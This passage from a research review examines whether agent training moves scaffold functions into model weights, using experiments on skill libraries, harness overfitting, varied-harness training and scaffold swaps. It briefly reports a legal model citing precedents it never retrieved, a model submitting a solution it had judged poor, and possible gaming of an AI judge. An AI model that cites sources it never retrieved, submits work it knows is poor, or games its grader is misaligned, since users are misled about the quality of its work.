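The final scores better show what the skills contributed. In ScienceWorld, success on the selected tasks rose by 65 points, but the finished model beat GRPO by only 4.2 on the ordinary test. Even that advantage is only partly due to skills in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues also trained a version that learned to write skills but never received them while attempting tasks. It scored 90.3% in ALFWorld and 41.5% in WebShop. Supplying the skills therefore added 4.5 points in ALFWorld (six games out of 134) and 3.6 in WebShop, about half of the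 total gain in each case.

### A trace in the probabilities

Shi and colleagues looked for absorption in the model's probabilities as well as in its success rate. They wrote ten rules for ALFWorld by drawing on earlier successes and failures, and used them to collect 24 successful attempts from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Then they trained one copy of the model with the rules in its prompt and another without them. For a model with weights θ, the likelihood gap on the 24 recorded attempts is

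Δ(θ) = L(θ, without rules) − L(θ, with rules)

L is the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower L means the model assigns the recorded text a higher probability. The gap measures how much the written rules help a model predict the same text. It shrinks if the model's weights come to encode what the rules used to provide. After 50 training steps, the gap had fallen by 38.3%.

A smaller gap could also mean that the model had become worse at using the rules, so the comparison without rules matters more. Without rules, the copy trained with them had an L of 0.6014 and the other copy had 0.6356, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 55% and 53%. On 16 new tasks, again without rules, the first copy succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and the second in 17.7%. This 5.3-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs in either group (6.4 and 7.9).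 Putting the rules back raised the first copy to 34.4%, so more of their benefit still came from the prompt than from the weights. The 24 attempts also came from only two games, and 16 of them involved putting the same credit card on the same shelf.

The main PATS experiment is more convincing. Instead of using fixed rules, it has a separate model edit a collection of advice during training. This model adds entries while the agent rarely succeeds, rewrites them as the agent's typical mistakes change, and deletes them once the agent does well. In ALFWorld, the collection grew from nothing to 29 entries, then shrank to seven by the end. Tested without any advice, the trained model completed 80.7% of 140 tasks, compared with 73.6% for a model that started from the same weights and trained without advice. In WebShop, a 7-billion-weight model scored 78.4%, against 73.7% for its control. These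 figures are averages, and in both comparisons the ranges over repeated runs don't come close to overlapping.

This is close to the full removal test. The matched control matters because PATS's 12.9-point gain over ordinary GRPO on ALFWorld includes 5.7 points that came with preparatory fine-tuning, which the control also received.

### Advice that makes the trained model worse

In another version of the experiment, Shi and colleagues began with a library of 55 skills. Adding it to the prompt raised the success rate at all five stages of training they checked, for instance from 10.2% to 15.2% after ten steps. But the model that started training with the library finished at 70.2% when tested without it, below the 73.6% of the model trained without a library. The result varied widely between runs, so the library may have made no difference, but it clearly didn't produce a lasting gain.

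One possible reason is that GRPO learns by comparing successes with failures. On a potato-cleaning task, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts with the library and in four with the advice PATS had developed. The library helped more with the task itself but left GRPO fewer failures to compare with the successes.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures. Its system uses GPT-5.5 to read a much smaller model's training records and write advice for it. General advice appears in at most half of the groups of attempts, so the model also practises without it. In ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 93.9% with all advice removed, 7.2 points above plain reinforcement learning. With a fixed library of published skills instead, the model ended 8.1 points below plain reinforcement learning. It also ended below that baseline when it was shown the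 system's own advice on every task, and when the system adopted new advice without first testing it on reserved tasks.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In mathematics, AutoScaffold added 1.4 points to one model and 2.0 to another. Zhang and colleagues followed the settings of earlier papers but took their baseline scores from those papers, so their control is less exact than the one in PATS.

### Removing a whole workflow

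The advice in these experiments was text, but a scaffold can also make a model work through a fixed series of calls. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tried to train such a procedure into Qwen3-8B. One of their harnesses, for classifying legal cases, retrieves similar past cases, has the model draft an answer, retrieves cases for and against the draft, and then has the model make a final decision. During training, the model sees only the question and answers it. A frozen copy of the original model, which also sees the material the harness has gathered, supplies a target probability for every token of that answer. The model therefore learns to reproduce the harness's effect when the harness is absent.

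On the legal test, the original model scored 55.3 alone and 60.2 in the harness. After training, it scored 69.5 alone and 68.4 in the harness, compared with 62.4 for a model trained with GRPO. On a chemistry test, the trained model scored 90.8% alone, barely above GRPO's 90.0%, and 83.6% in the harness. Each reported score is the method's best during training, chosen using the test results, so small differences mean little.

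Late in training with the legal harness, 97.5% of a sample of the model's written arguments cited a specific past case as evidence, although none had been retrieved. With GRPO, the figure was 5%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the form of reasoning from precedents but not the stored precedents. Citations in the harness referred to real records, but without it nothing ensures that the cited cases exist, and the experiment didn't check. The researchers also note that this kind of training can't replace live access to outside information.

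Training a model on text that includes the scaffold can teach it to try to use the scaffold. *SkillCore* (2026), a study of supervised fine-tuning, shows this most clearly. It trained models on the same recorded attempts, once with the skill text deleted and once with it kept. A Qwen model with 72 billion weights tried to call a skill in 33.6% of tests before training, 0.9% after training with the text deleted, and 59.5% after training with it kept. For an 8-billion-weight model, the rates after training were 2.6% with the text deleted and 44.5% with it kept.

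### Skills in small trained modules

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From History to State*, put procedures somewhere between the prompt and the base weights. They freeze the base model and train a separate adapter for each family of tasks, such as heating household objects or shopping. For a frozen weight matrix W₀, the adapter changes the calculation to

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A

A and B are narrow matrices that share a small dimension r, and α is a scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which together contain about 2% as many numbers as the whole model. Each adapter takes up 0.5 to 0.7 gigabytes, and the software loads the one that suits the task.

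With Qwen3-8B, the adapters completed 89.6% of unseen ALFWorld games and 76.8% of WebShop tasks. The ALFWorld prompts averaged 180 tokens per turn, compared with 1,320 for a ReAct agent that kept its full history. But a hand-written program still had to track progress and give the model a summary of it, such as which product options were already selected. Without this summary, a trained WebShop model reached only 61.2%. Training had taught the adapter how to shop, but the software still had to supply the earlier steps of each purchase.

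The adapters don't transfer to new kinds of task without further training. They also make it harder to separate model from scaffold, because an adapter consists of weights but can be added or removed as easily as a tool. An evaluator who tests only the base model will miss the abilities the adapter adds.

### Two student projects

Two small course projects by Stanford students gave mostly weak or negative results. The first tested whether showing a model a list of valid actions on every turn makes it dependent on the list. The students trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation games, once with the list and once with only fixed examples of the action format. When tested without the list, the two trained models scored 27.3% and 28.1%, compared with 18.8% for the untrained model. Training with the list therefore produced no lasting benefit and no visible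 dependence.

Both models scored 1.3% on ALFWorld, which the students had kept out of training. The untrained model scored the same. Adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld didn't help. The students found no sign of a general skill, but they could have missed a small effect because the scores were so close to zero and they did only one training run per condition.

The second project used a harness for legal work that classifies the task, links each statement to a source, and has the model check and repair its draft. With this harness, a Qwen model with 9 billion weights met 69.1% of the grading criteria, up from 40.3%. After the model was fine-tuned on records from the harness and returned to a plain one, it met 39.9%, no better than before. A method close to Zhao and colleagues' reached 45.9%.

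GRPO reached 67.5% in the plain harness, which the students describe as the most successful transfer. But their training rewarded the model for meeting the grading criteria in the plain harness, so GRPO is closer to the control in a removal test. It beat every method meant to copy the legal harness. The same AI judge supplied the training rewards and the final grades, so some of the gain may come from learning to score well with that judge. No version of the Qwen model met all the criteria for any of the 188 test tasks.

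A model may fail to absorb a harness because the training method is poor or because the model is too small. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) considers the possibility that a harness lets a model represent procedures that would otherwise require a larger network. If so, training the same model further wouldn't enable it to absorb the harness.

### What a test on a frontier model would need

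In the closest comparisons, PATS and SkillScaffold, training models with written advice improved their later performance without the advice by roughly 4 to 7 points. This is evidence that models can absorb procedures, at least in household games and simulated shopping. But the reinforcement learning experiments used models of no more than 14 billion weights, and none removed part of the scaffold from a coding agent that works for hours, so they don't show how much of a frontier agent's planning came from its training.

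A developer could find out by branching a training run. Two copies of a late checkpoint would continue training on the same software tasks with the same computing budget, one with an instruction to reproduce each bug before editing and one without it. Both would then work on new repositories without the instruction, but with the same shell, permissions and time. The developer would measure the success rate and how often each copy ran the failing test before its first edit. The second measure would show whether the habit had moved into the weights, even if both copies fixed the same number of bugs. Each branch would need several runs, because a difference of 5 points can easily be noise.

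An outside evaluator usually can't train the second copy, but can still remove the instruction from the finished agent. This is often enough for a safety decision. If a dangerous behaviour continues, deleting the instruction won't prevent it, wherever the model learned it. If the behaviour stops, the evaluator can't conclude that the model is incapable of it, because another user could put the instruction back.

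## Models fitted to the harness they were trained in

Moving a model from Codex to Claude Code changes the scaffold much more than deleting one instruction does, because the tool names, tool-call format, context layout and stopping rule all change at once. If reinforcement learning has taught the model to repair bugs, much of that skill should survive the move. But during training, an attempt is rewarded only if the harness can parse its tool calls and the model's habits suit the loop, so training reinforces the syntax and habits of a successful attempt along with the idea behind the repair.

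Researchers call it harness overfitting when a model learns a task partly as a set of moves for one harness and so does worse in others.

### Format, context structure and control flow

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Kuaishou, describes three forms of harness overfitting.

Format overfitting affects how the model writes its actions. Suppose that in training, the model ran the tests for the date bug with a structured function call. In a harness that reads commands from a code block, it may keep writing function calls, which the harness can't parse, so the tests never run even though the model chose the right command. According to the report, which gives no figure, such failures rise significantly when the format changes. The effect may be large, since Xu and colleagues' Qwen model at first repaired far fewer bugs in Codex than in the more familiar Qwen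 Code.

Context-structure overfitting occurs when a model depends on the order of its history. If the latest error message always came at the end of the context in training, the model may have learned to respond to whatever comes at the end. If another harness puts a list of changed files after the error message, the model may choose a worse next step even though it has the same information.

In control-flow overfitting, a model comes to depend on the harness's loop. Some harnesses interrupt the model every few steps to ask it to review its progress, and they decide when the work is finished. A model trained with these interruptions never had to start a review itself. In a bare loop, it may edit the date function and stop without running the tests again. The model has failed to absorb the habit of reviewing its work, much as the small SkillRL model failed to absorb its skills and did well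 only while its skill library was in the prompt.

Kuaishou addresses this by varying all three during training. The model is trained with several tool-call formats, with full, shortened and summarised histories, and with loops ranging from minimal ones to ones with explicit planning and reflection. Kuaishou also renames tools and injects faults, such as missing software packages and truncated output, so that the model learns to continue after something goes wrong.

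The report doesn't measure how well this works. Its main benchmark scores all come from Claude Code, which was one of the training harnesses, and it includes no model trained in a single harness for comparison.

### An agent that relies on its variables

May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, measured one dependence of this kind by combining two training conditions with two test conditions. Their agents act by writing Python code, which an interpreter runs. In a persistent runtime, the variables the code creates remain on the next turn. In a stateless runtime, the interpreter clears them after every turn, although the task continues from where it was.

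In the main task, the agent inspects items with hidden properties and then selects the most valuable set it can find under a weight limit. It needs a table of what it has learned. In the persistent runtime it can keep the table in a variable, but in the stateless one it has to either print the table, so that the text stays in the context, or inspect the items again.

May and colleagues collected recordings of the same 1,000 tasks in both runtimes and trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to imitate them, one copy per runtime. Each copy then attempted 25 new tasks in both runtimes. The researchers also varied how many tool calls one block of code could make. Building the table takes about 50 calls, so the whole inspection fits within a limit of 80 per turn but not within a limit of 25. Each score is the value of the selected items as a share of the best possible value.

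| Training runtime | Test runtime | 80 calls per turn | 25 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With 80 calls per turn, the agent trained with persistent variables performed fairly well without them. It rebuilt its table whenever the interpreter cleared it, which took 4.4 times as many tokens as in the persistent runtime. With 25 calls per turn, the interpreter stopped each round of inspections partway and erased the partial table, so the agent started again from the beginning. It averaged 681 inspections per task but saw only about 26 different items. The total number of calls was not the problem, since 40 turns of 25 calls allow 1,000.

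The agent trained without persistent variables also did worse when switched to the persistent runtime, even though that runtime removes no capabilities. Its score fell by more than half at both limits. Each agent did best in the runtime it had trained in, so one runtime being harder than the other can't explain the pattern.

The prompt always stated which runtime was in use and gave matching examples. The agent trained with persistent variables was therefore told when the runtime was stateless, but it still wrote code that referred to variables the interpreter had cleared. With the 80-call limit, this caused an error on nearly four turns per task.

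May and colleagues then tried to repair the mismatch by changing the harness. When the call limit interrupted a turn, they preserved the variables for the next turn but left the prompt unchanged, which recovered only 17% of the lost quality. Naming the surviving variables in the prompt reduced how often the agent started over, from 86% to 31% of the turns after an interruption, but didn't improve the result. Besides the data, the agent needed a way to resume the interrupted work, which its training had apparently not taught it.

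The collapse doesn't happen in every task. In two others, one about navigation and one about discovering a hidden rule, the agents rarely or never reached the 25-call limit, and tightening it didn't noticeably widen the gap between the runtimes. The training also used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and the stateless recordings were more than twice as long as the persistent ones. But the tighter limit had the same effect on the main task with models from Mistral and Meta. A setting in the harness can therefore determine whether the same mismatch mostly raises the bill or causes almost complete failure.

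### Harness Scaling: 18 harnesses instead of one

The largest controlled test of varied training is the Harness Scaling study (October 2026) by Bai and colleagues, who built the 243 harnesses from three versions of each of five parts. They trained on only 18 of them, chosen so that every version of a part appears equally often, and so does every pair of versions from two different parts. Two parts with three versions each have 3² = 9 pairs. If each pair appears λ times, the number of harnesses is

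N = 9λ

Designs of this kind also have a known lower limit, which here is

N ≥ 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11

Nine harnesses are too few, so 18 is the smallest possible number. Each version then appears in six harnesses and each pair in two.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion weights on a pool of 13,500 tasks that involve working with a folder of files. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of training in one plain harness, built from the simplest version of each part. They tested all the models in 18 new combinations of the same parts and in Claude Code, which they had not used in training. The table shows the scores in Claude Code for models trained with GRPO. ClawGym-Bench resembles the training tasks, PinchBench covers research, coding and scheduling, and JobBench-Easy contains harder professional work.

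| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Trained in one harness | Trained in 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ClawGym-Bench | 33.90 | 38.96 | 45.37 |
| 4B, JobBench-Easy | 6.78 | 5.79 | 14.83 |
| 4B, PinchBench | 32.74 | 40.95 | 51.47 |
| 30B, ClawGym-Bench | 37.56 | 46.02 | 49.62 |
| 30B, JobBench-Easy | 7.04 | 10.05 | 14.20 |
| 30B, PinchBench | 51.48 | 50.25 | 59.78 |

The most striking result is the smaller model's on JobBench-Easy. After 300 updates in one harness, it scored slightly lower in Claude Code than before training, while varied training more than doubled its score. Alone, this result would suggest that single-harness training teaches nothing that carries over to other harnesses.

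The other rows don't support that. Bai and colleagues also trained both models with PPO, which gives twelve comparisons between an untrained model and one trained in a single harness. In Claude Code, single-harness training raised ten of these scores, by up to 15 points, and lowered two by about a point each, so some of the skill usually transferred. Varied training did better than single-harness training in all twelve cases, though once by only 0.08 points.

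A developer who tested only in the training harness would have missed this advantage. On ClawGym-Bench, the 30-billion-weight model scored 59.82 in the plain harness after training there, and 59.63 after varied training. In the 18 new combinations, it scored 48.12 after training in the plain harness and 58.60 after varied training, so varied training removed nearly all of the loss within this family of harnesses. In Claude Code, the scores were 46.02 and 49.62, so even the model with varied training scored 10 points lower than in the plain harness. Claude Code may be harder for this model, or it may differ from the plain harness in ways that the 18 combinations didn't cover.

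The result also depends on which single harness is used for comparison. Bai and colleagues trained the smaller model separately in three other fixed harnesses and averaged its scores over the three benchmarks. In Claude Code, the model trained in the plain harness from the main comparison scored 28.57, the other three single-harness models scored 32.72, 33.11 and 36.11, and the model with varied training scored 37.22. Against the best single harness, the advantage of varied training falls from 8.7 points to 1.1, although it is still 5.1 points in the 18 new combinations.

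That best harness had a prompt written as a product description, renamed tools mixed with useless ones, extra data around every result, heavy compaction, and a workflow with planning and regular checks. It may have helped because it is closer to a commercial product like Claude Code, or because a model can't rely on easy cues in a cluttered setting. Realism alone doesn't seem to be enough, since training the smaller model with GRPO in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with a complex harness, gave an average of only 33.38 in Claude Code.

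More variety also wasn't always better. On ClawGym-Bench and PinchBench, training on three harnesses that together contained every version of every part produced about three quarters of the smaller model's improvement over training in Claude Code alone. Training on eighteen harnesses chosen at random worked about as well on these benchmarks as training on those three. Training on all 243 did worse than training on the selected 18, probably because the number of updates stayed the same. At 16 tasks per update, 300 updates provide 4,800 groups of attempts, about 267 for each of 18 harnesses but only 20 for each of 243.

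### Transfer between existing harnesses

Yu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with harnesses that people already use. They trained their 30-billion-weight model either in ZeroClaw alone, a lightweight version of OpenClaw, or in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. Both setups used the same tasks and the same two training stages, imitation and reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of ClawEval tasks solved in a single attempt, with the change from the untrained model in brackets.

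| Training | Tested in ZeroClaw | Tested in OpenClaw | Tested in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| ZeroClaw only | 46.0 (+13.5) | 14.7 (+3.3) | 16.8 (+4.6) |
| All three | 48.5 (+16.0) | 20.9 (+9.5) | 32.5 (+20.3) |

Training in ZeroClaw alone improved the model in OpenClaw and Codex, where it had never trained, but by much less than in ZeroClaw itself. The larger gains in the bottom row come from training that included OpenClaw and Codex, so they show how much the model could still learn by training in those harnesses, not how much transferred. In Codex, training in ZeroClaw alone produced less than a quarter of the gain from training in all three.

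One likely reason is that the harnesses present the benchmark's tools differently. ZeroClaw lets researchers add tools directly. OpenClaw and Codex don't easily allow this, so the model has to learn about the tools from separate instruction files. The task is the same, but a model trained in ZeroClaw hasn't practiced that extra step.

Yang and colleagues' model showed a smaller transfer effect after a stage in which it practised code repair without an agent loop, by writing patches for files that might contain the bug. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.4 points in that format and by 1 point in OpenHands. The 1-point gain is weak evidence alone, but it is what one would expect if writing a good patch is useful in any harness.

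Training a model in a second harness can also lower its success rate in the first. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps. Its success rate in DeepSeek's harness was 48.98% when they trained it only there, but 46.69% when they mixed in Claude Code. A 9-billion-weight model lost a similar amount, though both models improved slightly on a software benchmark.

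Their own method varies the harness more selectively. The model first attempts each task in the original harness, and training uses modified versions of it only if every attempt fails. With this training, the smaller model reached 56.87% in the original harness. Part of this gain came from the extra attempts, since a control that only retried failed tasks in the same harness reached 51.91%. The selectively trained model also did better than the others in Claude Code and OpenClaw, without training in either, but Zhang and colleagues found that it still did best in its original harness.

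The main evidence for much larger models comes from *MiMo-V2.6*. Xiaomi built small harnesses from interchangeable parts and trained in four of them, rather than in complete commercial harnesses. The prompts in commercial harnesses contain many requirements that the reward doesn't measure, so the model can learn to ignore them. Their parts are also tightly connected, which makes it hard to change one at a time. In three harnesses not used for training (Codex, Claude Code and a minimal one), the average score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from about 50% to 66%.

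Xiaomi doesn't report a matching run trained in a single harness. Any successful training on software tasks would probably have produced some of the 16-point improvement, as in most of Bai and colleagues' comparisons. The result shows that training in small, artificial harnesses can improve a large model's performance in commercial ones, but not how much of the improvement came from the variety of harnesses.

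### CORE-Bench and two versions of Opus

Developers of commercial models seldom publish such comparisons, so outsiders have to look for signs of a fit between model and harness in test scores. The best-known case involves CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares models under equal conditions, had been running every model on this benchmark in the same scaffold, CORE-Agent, where Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 42%. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that the model did far better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* confirmed this in December 2025 and also gave results for the older Opus 4.1.

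| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 41% | about −10 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

If a scaffold added the same number of points to every model, the two changes would be equal. The difference between them is called the interaction:

(78 − 42) − (41 − 51) = 36 + 10 = 46 points

The ranking of the models also reverses between harnesses. Opus 4.1 leads by 9 points in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 leads by about 37 in Claude Code. A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would have made the newer model look worse than the older one.

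These scores predate the team's corrections to the grading. Some correct answers were marked wrong because of tiny rounding differences or because the agent used another valid method. After the team checked such answers by hand and removed one impossible task, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code scored 95%. The announcement doesn't give corrected scores for the other three combinations, so the comparison has to use the original scores, which the grading errors may have affected unequally.

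The benchmark is also small. When Opus 4.5 scored 95%, it failed only two tasks, which implies about 40 tasks in total. If we treat the four scores as independent samples of that size, the interaction has a standard error of about 15 points, so 46 points is unlikely to be chance. The reversal is less certain, because with so few tasks, Opus 4.1's 9-point lead in CORE-Agent and its 10-point loss in Claude Code could each easily be luck.

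The HAL team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work especially well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones.

Two other Anthropic models complicate both explanations. Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, but the older Sonnet 4 also rose, from 33% to 47%, and the two gains differ by only 4 points. Special tuning of the 4.5 models can't explain Sonnet 4's 14-point gain. And if detailed instructions mainly helped weaker models, Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four in CORE-Agent, should have scored lower without them. Claude Code may be the better scaffold for most models on this benchmark, with Opus 4.1 as the exception and with tuning or obstructive instructions adding to Opus 4.5's unusually large gain.

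To help separate these explanations, the team could remove the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent and run Opus 4.5 in it again. If the score rose to about 78%, that would mean the instructions had been the main obstacle. If it stayed near 42%, the cause would more likely be something in Claude Code itself, such as its tools, or the model's training to use them.

Whatever the cause, the result undermined the HAL team's assumption that models and scaffolds are only loosely coupled, which would make it fair to test every model in the same scaffold. The team now planned to look for scaffolds that suit particular models, and called on AI companies to disclose which scaffold they use when they publish results. A standard scaffold can badly understate the most a model can do. In this one, Opus 4.5 scored little more than half of what it achieved in Claude Code.

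### Will models be locked to their makers' harnesses?

The HAL team also saw an advantage in the market for finished products for companies that make both a model and a harness, because they can train the two to fit each other. An independent developer can only adjust the harness, and has to do so again with every new model.

Breunig (2026) argues in *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* that as the large AI companies train their own harness designs into their models, independent harnesses become less useful with those models. Customers could once have countered this by fine-tuning the model for their own software, but OpenAI was winding down that service. Breunig expects such models to resemble appliances more than general platforms. They may be more reliable, and many businesses may accept being tied to one supplier in return.

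There is still little evidence for this. Breunig's example is one programmer, Mario Zechner, who was struggling to get particular behaviour from a GPT model in the independent harness Pi. The CORE-Bench scores fit the argument only if tuning explains much of Opus 4.5's gain, which nobody has shown.

Training a model inside a harness does not have to lock it into that harness. In the experiments with varied training, a model learned to work in many harnesses without getting noticeably worse in the original one (scores of 59.82 and 59.63). Xiaomi's model improved in Codex and Claude Code, which are other companies' products.

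This reply covers what developers can do, but not whether they will do it, which is the subject of Breunig's argument. Varied training takes extra work, and a company that sells its own coding agent has little reason to make its model work better in a competitor's agent. But companies also sell model access to customers who build their own software, so they have some reason to care about other harnesses.

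Customers are in a stronger position if they have the weights. Bai and colleagues started from models that anyone can download, so another developer could train the same models in a different set of harnesses. With a closed model and no fine-tuning, the customer can change only the prompt and the software around the model. In May and colleagues' experiment, those changes failed to restore the lost performance.

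## How much scaffolds still add to trained models

If training has moved planning and self-correction into the weights, a model should lose little when it moves from a scaffold that prescribes them to a bare loop. McAteer describes a continuing process in which models absorb parts of the harness and engineers then delete those parts. Experiments that keep the weights fixed and change only the scaffold can test the prediction. For a model with weights θ, they measure

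G(θ) = S(θ, elaborate) − S(θ, simple)

where S is the score on the same tasks in each scaffold.

If absorption has occurred, G should be small, but G can also be small for other reasons. If a model already solves 95% of the tasks in a bare loop, no scaffold can add more than 5 points. One part of a scaffold can help as much as another part hurts, and some scaffolds may never have helped any model. A large G is also ambiguous. If the elaborate scaffold has a search engine and the simple one doesn't, G mostly measures the value of the search engine.

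### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR usually measures time horizons in two general scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much work has gone into them, so METR compared them with its own scaffolds in February 2026.

METR compared Opus 4.5's time horizon in Claude Code with its time horizon in METR's plain ReAct loop. Claude Code adds a much longer prompt, to-do lists for long tasks, and subagents that the model can start to search code or plan. Claude Code had the longer time horizon in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random resamples of the results), close to the 50% expected if the two scaffolds performed equally well. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

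In the GPT-5 comparison, by contrast, METR's own scaffold, Triframe, had the more elaborate workflow. Before every action, one subagent gives advice, several others propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. Codex, a single loop with a longer prompt and a better editing tool, beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples. METR doesn't count this difference as significant, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 gains something from the extra structure, or from the extra computing power that all those calls use. In METR's preliminary figures, GPT-5 also did better in Triframe than in ReAct, while Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct. So only the Opus result is direct evidence that a model can do without an elaborate scaffold.

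Even there, a share near 50% means only that the two estimates are close, and the true difference could still be sizeable in either direction. Claude Code and Codex are also made mainly for people who check the work as it goes, and nobody does that in METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once wrote a four-step plan, realised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A to-do list that helps on some tasks and hurts on others could leave the average unchanged.

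The 36 points that Opus 4.5 gained on CORE-Bench by switching to Claude Code don't contradict this, because its previous scaffold included detailed instructions and so was more than a bare loop.

### Harnesses that decide less

Microsoft Research and several Chinese universities built a harness on the assumption that instructions now do more harm than good. *Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the "Bitter Lesson", the principle that building knowledge into AI systems by hand helps at first but general methods eventually do better. The harness has a prompt of about 200 words that prescribes no workflow. The model gets a shell, sets its own time limit for each command, and can edit its own history to shorten it. A meter shows how much context, money and time the model has used. *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026) puts the fixed text at about 350 tokens, compared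 with 8,500 in Claude Code and 15,100 in Codex.

Zeng and colleagues tested three families of frontier models in five domains, including command-line work and operating a computer. Freehand beat the first-party harness, made by the model's own developer, in all 11 settings. It scored 5.1 points higher on average and cost 49% less. If the two harnesses were equally likely to win each setting, Freehand would have a 1-in-2,048 chance of winning all 11. The settings share models and benchmarks, so the true chance is higher, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

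Freehand also beat a harness that offered only a shell but fixed the workflow and the time limits, so having fewer tools can't explain its whole lead. The models apparently chose their procedure, waiting times and when to compact better than the presets did, and these are the functions that absorption is supposed to have moved into the weights. The harness still contributes a lot. A model has no record of what its last call cost unless something outside it keeps count, and it can edit its history only because the harness stores that history where the shell can reach it.

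A tiny replication shows how a single preset, such as a time limit, can account for a difference in scores. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The harness that decides least wins*, built a prescriptive harness and a minimal, Freehand-like one, then ran Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on eight small tasks, twice each. The prescriptive harness stopped every command after 20 seconds, but one task involved a build that takes 35 seconds. That task caused all three of the prescriptive harness's failures, while the minimal harness had none. Both harnesses passed everything on the other seven tasks, where the minimal one was 13 to 17% cheaper. The failures came from the time limit rather than from any loss of a model's ability to plan, and a higher limit would have fixed them as well as the freer harness did.

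### A swap compared with a rerun

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination of model and scaffold once, although scores vary between identical runs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which scores differed by up to 6 points across ten reruns of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified. They therefore compared the differences between harnesses with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated at least some runs for every model.

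Mini-SWE-agent is close to the simplest harness possible. It has a single shell tool and no context management, so an attempt ends when the history outgrows the context window. Claude Code has a long prompt, separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and automatic compaction. On the 45 hardest tasks in the benchmark, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as running the same harness again.

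Four of the models also attempted the rest of the benchmark, which is large enough to detect smaller differences. The table shows Claude Code's lead over mini-SWE-agent on that part.

| Model | Claude Code's lead, in points | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | −4.7 to +1.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | −3.7 to +1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | 0.0 to +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 |

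The average effect is 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The interval excludes an average effect of more than about a point, so this is better evidence than a finding of no significant difference. Opus 5.5 solved 93.1% of these tasks in mini-SWE-agent, so part of the explanation is that it had little room to improve. But on the 45 hardest tasks, where it had more room, it solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 36 or 37 in Claude Code.

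Other software benchmarks give similar results. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness with only a shell was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex on 100 tasks, and more accurate with some models. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software for running AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 three times each in their makers' harnesses and in mini-SWE-agent. Both models scored lower on average in their makers' harnesses but finished sooner.

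When frontier models repair software, a long prescribed workflow seems to add almost nothing to a shell and a loop. It's hard to say how much of this is due to training. Liu and Han didn't include a model from 2023 that needed the workflow, so their experiment shows that the models they tested don't need it, but not when that became true.

### Do weaker models still need the structure?

If training gradually makes scaffolding unnecessary, G should be larger for weaker models. In Freehand's tests, lower-tier models did better in the first-party harnesses, by 5 to 7 points according to alokrm. This reversal suggests that the presets do help some models, which we couldn't learn by comparing only frontier models.

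Ramp, a company that sells finance software, ran a range of models on coding tasks both in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) plots how much each model's score changed in the generic harness against its score on a general index of AI ability. GPT-6 Luna, which scored 21 on the index, fell from 52.4% to 42.6% on the coding tasks. Fable 5.2, which scored 62 on the index, fell only from 73.4% to 73.0%, and Opus 5.5 rose by 3.4 points.

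Across the 13 models, the index accounts for about 30% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.304). If ability and harness loss were unrelated, a fit at least this strong would still appear about one time in twenty (p = 0.051). Much of the variation has other causes. For example, Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same index scores, 41 and 42, but Muse Wonder lost 0.8 points in the generic harness and Terra lost 9.8. Terra may fit its native harness unusually closely, or it may have learned less of what that harness supplies.

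Liu and Han's table shows the opposite pattern. The two Qwen models, the weakest of the four, did slightly better in the bare harness, and Opus 5.5 did slightly better in Claude Code. The differences are small, and Claude Code is Opus's own harness, so I would not infer a trend from these four models.

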